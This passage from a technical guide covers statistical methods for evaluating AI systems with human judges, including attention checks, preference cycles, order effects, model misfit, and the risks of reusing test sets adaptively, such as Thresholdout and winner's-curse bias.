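A few comparisons should have known answers, such as a correct reply against a copy with an obvious mistake. If 4 of 40 judges get such a comparison wrong, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 24%. Since a coin flip is right half the time, a 10% error rate could mean that 20% of judges are guessing.

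If each judge gives one answer, these comparisons measure the reliability of the whole group, and the 40 judges who answer them contribute nothing else. If each judge gives several answers, the comparisons can also identify unreliable judges, since someone who guesses has a 6% chance of getting four right. But passing such a test shows only that a judge was paying attention. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people who passed attention checks still gave some inconsistent answers, and personal characteristics predicted almost none of the variation.

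A "cannot tell" option can separate indifference from disagreement, but the learner has to decide beforehand how to analyse it. Suppose 30% of judges choose it and the others split 75 to 25. Giving half of each undecided vote to each reply changes the result to 67.5 to 32.5 and reduces the estimated score difference from 1.10 to 0.73. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found the same kind of bias in their simulations, where the confidence intervals became narrower but the estimates were further from the truth. They recommend forced choices unless the analysis models ties. The learner can include a comparison between two identical replies to see how judges use the option.

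### Looking for cycles, order effects and misfit

A cycle occurs when reply 3 beats reply 7, reply 7 beats reply 12 and reply 12 beats reply 3. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can make all three of these wins more likely than not, but cycles are common in small samples even when the model is right. If twenty replies are equally good and each pair's winner is random, about 285 of the 1,140 groups of three will form a cycle. The learner should compare the number of cycles in the judge's answers with the number in answers simulated from the fitted scores.

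The sum of the log-odds around a cycle gives stronger evidence, since it should be zero under the model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40 among 100 judges. The log-odds are 0.41 for each pair and 1.22 in total, with a standard error of 0.35 for the total, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The pooled answers can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. If a third of judges rank the replies 3, 7, 12, another third rank them 7, 12, 3 and the rest rank them 12, 3, 7, then reply 3 beats 7, 7 beats 12 and 12 beats 3, each by two to one. A judge's own preferences can be checked for a cycle only if that judge answers all three comparisons.

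Order effects appear when the same query gets different answers at different positions. If 100 judges see a query first and 60% prefer reply 3, while another 100 see it fifth and 45% prefer reply 3, the difference is about two standard errors. This comparison is fair only if the learner assigned the positions at random. With many queries, a few differences of this size will occur by chance, so the learner should look for a pattern across all of them.

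To check for other kinds of misfit, the learner compares the observed share for each pair with the share that the fitted scores predict. For a pair with $n$ answers and predicted share $p$, the standardised difference is

$$z = \frac{\text{observed share} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}.$$

In the design with 40 pairs and 10 answers for each, the squares of these differences should add up to about 21, which is the 40 pairs minus the 19 score differences the learner estimated. If the model were right, the total would exceed 39 only about 1% of the time. With two answers per pair, this calculation is unreliable, and the learner should again compare the total with simulated answers. The learner can also check which pairs fit badly. If they are mostly pairs of near-copies whose winners do better than predicted, the cause may be the one Bakshi and colleagues found in Arena votes.

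Unusual judges can also cause misfit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk fit the scores without one judge, calculate how likely that judge's answers are under those scores, and repeat this for each judge. In one study, this flagged 1 of 18 judges. They looked at that judge's answers, found a different opinion about three of the methods but no sign of carelessness, and kept the answers. The learner should write down its grounds for excluding judges before it sees any results, or it may discard the judges it disagrees with.

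### Fixing the claims as well as the questions

A fixed set of questions makes it easier to say how far the results can be trusted, as long as the learner also fixes what it will estimate from the answers. Suppose each of $n$ judges reads a randomly chosen transcript and says whether the system failed. Hoeffding's bound, a general result about averages, limits the chance that the observed rate $\hat p$ is at least $\varepsilon$ away from the true rate $p$:

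$$P(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 740.$$

Suppose the learner wants to estimate 100 rates from the same sample, such as the share of transcripts that are about medicine and contain a failure. The chance that at least one estimate is too far off is at most the sum of the chances for each estimate. Replacing 2/0.05 with 200/0.05 gives about 1,660 answers, so 100 rates need only about 2.2 times as many answers as one. The usual normal approximation gives lower numbers, about 385 answers for one rate and 1,210 for 100, but the number of answers still grows much more slowly than the number of rates.

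This guarantee doesn't hold if the learner chooses its claims after looking at the answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of answers a learner needs when using ordinary averages can then grow in proportion to the number of claims. If the claims are fixed in advance, the answers needed grow only with the logarithm of that number.

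One of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose a new system is no better or worse than the old one on any of 100 independent measures, and judges compare the two systems on 740 tasks. The learner checks which system is ahead on each measure. It then builds an index that counts every measure in whichever direction favours the new system, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The true average of this index is zero, but the expected average in the sample is

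$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{\pi \times 740}} \approx 0.29.$$

The standard error would be 0.037 for an index chosen in advance, so the new system appears to be about eight standard errors ahead, even though the learner looked at the data only once before choosing its final claim.

The safest remedy is to explore one set of answers and test the resulting claims on another. A learner could study a first batch, write down up to 100 claims and test them on 1,660 fresh answers. Every further round of exploration needs another fresh batch.

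Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to use the same test data many times. The learner can examine one set of data freely but can consult a second set, the holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. For each rate the learner asks about, the program follows these steps:

1. Calculate the rate in both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, return the rate from the open set.
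3. Otherwise, return the holdout rate with some noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the learner's claims hold up on the holdout set, the learner finds out almost nothing about that set, so it can't fit later claims to chance patterns there.

A test of Thresholdout used artificial data with 10,000 attributes and 10,000 examples in each of the training and holdout sets. The labels were random, so no method could predict them correctly more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed related to the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them. The accuracy measured on an ordinary holdout was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy.

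The formal guarantee requires far more data than most learners have. For 100 rates, an error of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires about 5.5 million answers. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used less noise in the experiment. A learner with a few thousand human answers can still reveal as little as possible, but without the theorem's guarantee.

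### Using one evaluation set many times

The same problem arises when a developer uses one fixed set of tasks to choose among many versions of a system. Suppose 20 versions each succeed on 70% of tasks in general, and the developer tests them all on the same 740 tasks. If the versions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, occurs even if the developer chose all 20 versions in advance, but Hoeffding's bound then limits the error.

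If the developer uses each score to design the next version, the possible versions form a tree like the one for adaptive queries. To be safe, the bound must cover every version in the tree, including those the developer would have built if earlier results had been different. Suppose the developer tests up to 100 versions, never sees the tasks and learns only whether each version passed. The table shows how many tasks are enough for every version's measured success rate to be within 5 percentage points of its true rate, with 95% confidence.

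| What the developer learns during testing | Possible versions | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 versions are fixed | 100 | 1,660 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after the third pass | 166,750 | 3,140 |
| Pass or fail for all 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 14,600 |

Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting for a second method, SparseValidate, which limits how often the holdout can return a particular answer. Exact scores create many more branches than pass-or-fail results. Public leaderboards can also limit the branches. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism, which announces a new best score only when the improvement is large enough. For a given accuracy, the Ladder needs a test set about as large as a fixed list of submissions would.

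In practice, reuse has often done less harm than these worst cases suggest. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle data analysis competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that final scores on the site frequently showed significant overfitting to the public test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that when researchers built fresh test sets for heavily used benchmarks, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. Rankings can therefore remain useful even when the scores are too high.

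This is less reassuring when a program searches automatically for the best settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which such a search substantially overfitted the data used to guide it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers developers who use benchmark items to improve a system's prompts. Its method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the items, selecting a prompt on one part and evaluating it on another. The formal guarantee covers a shortlist that stays fixed after the search ends, not an unrestricted search.

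A simpler precaution is to keep some tasks in reserve. The developer can use the main set as often as it likes to choose a version, then run that version once on 740 reserved tasks and have people judge the results. That score is within 5 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however many versions came before. If the developer then improves the system, it needs a new reserve for the next final test.
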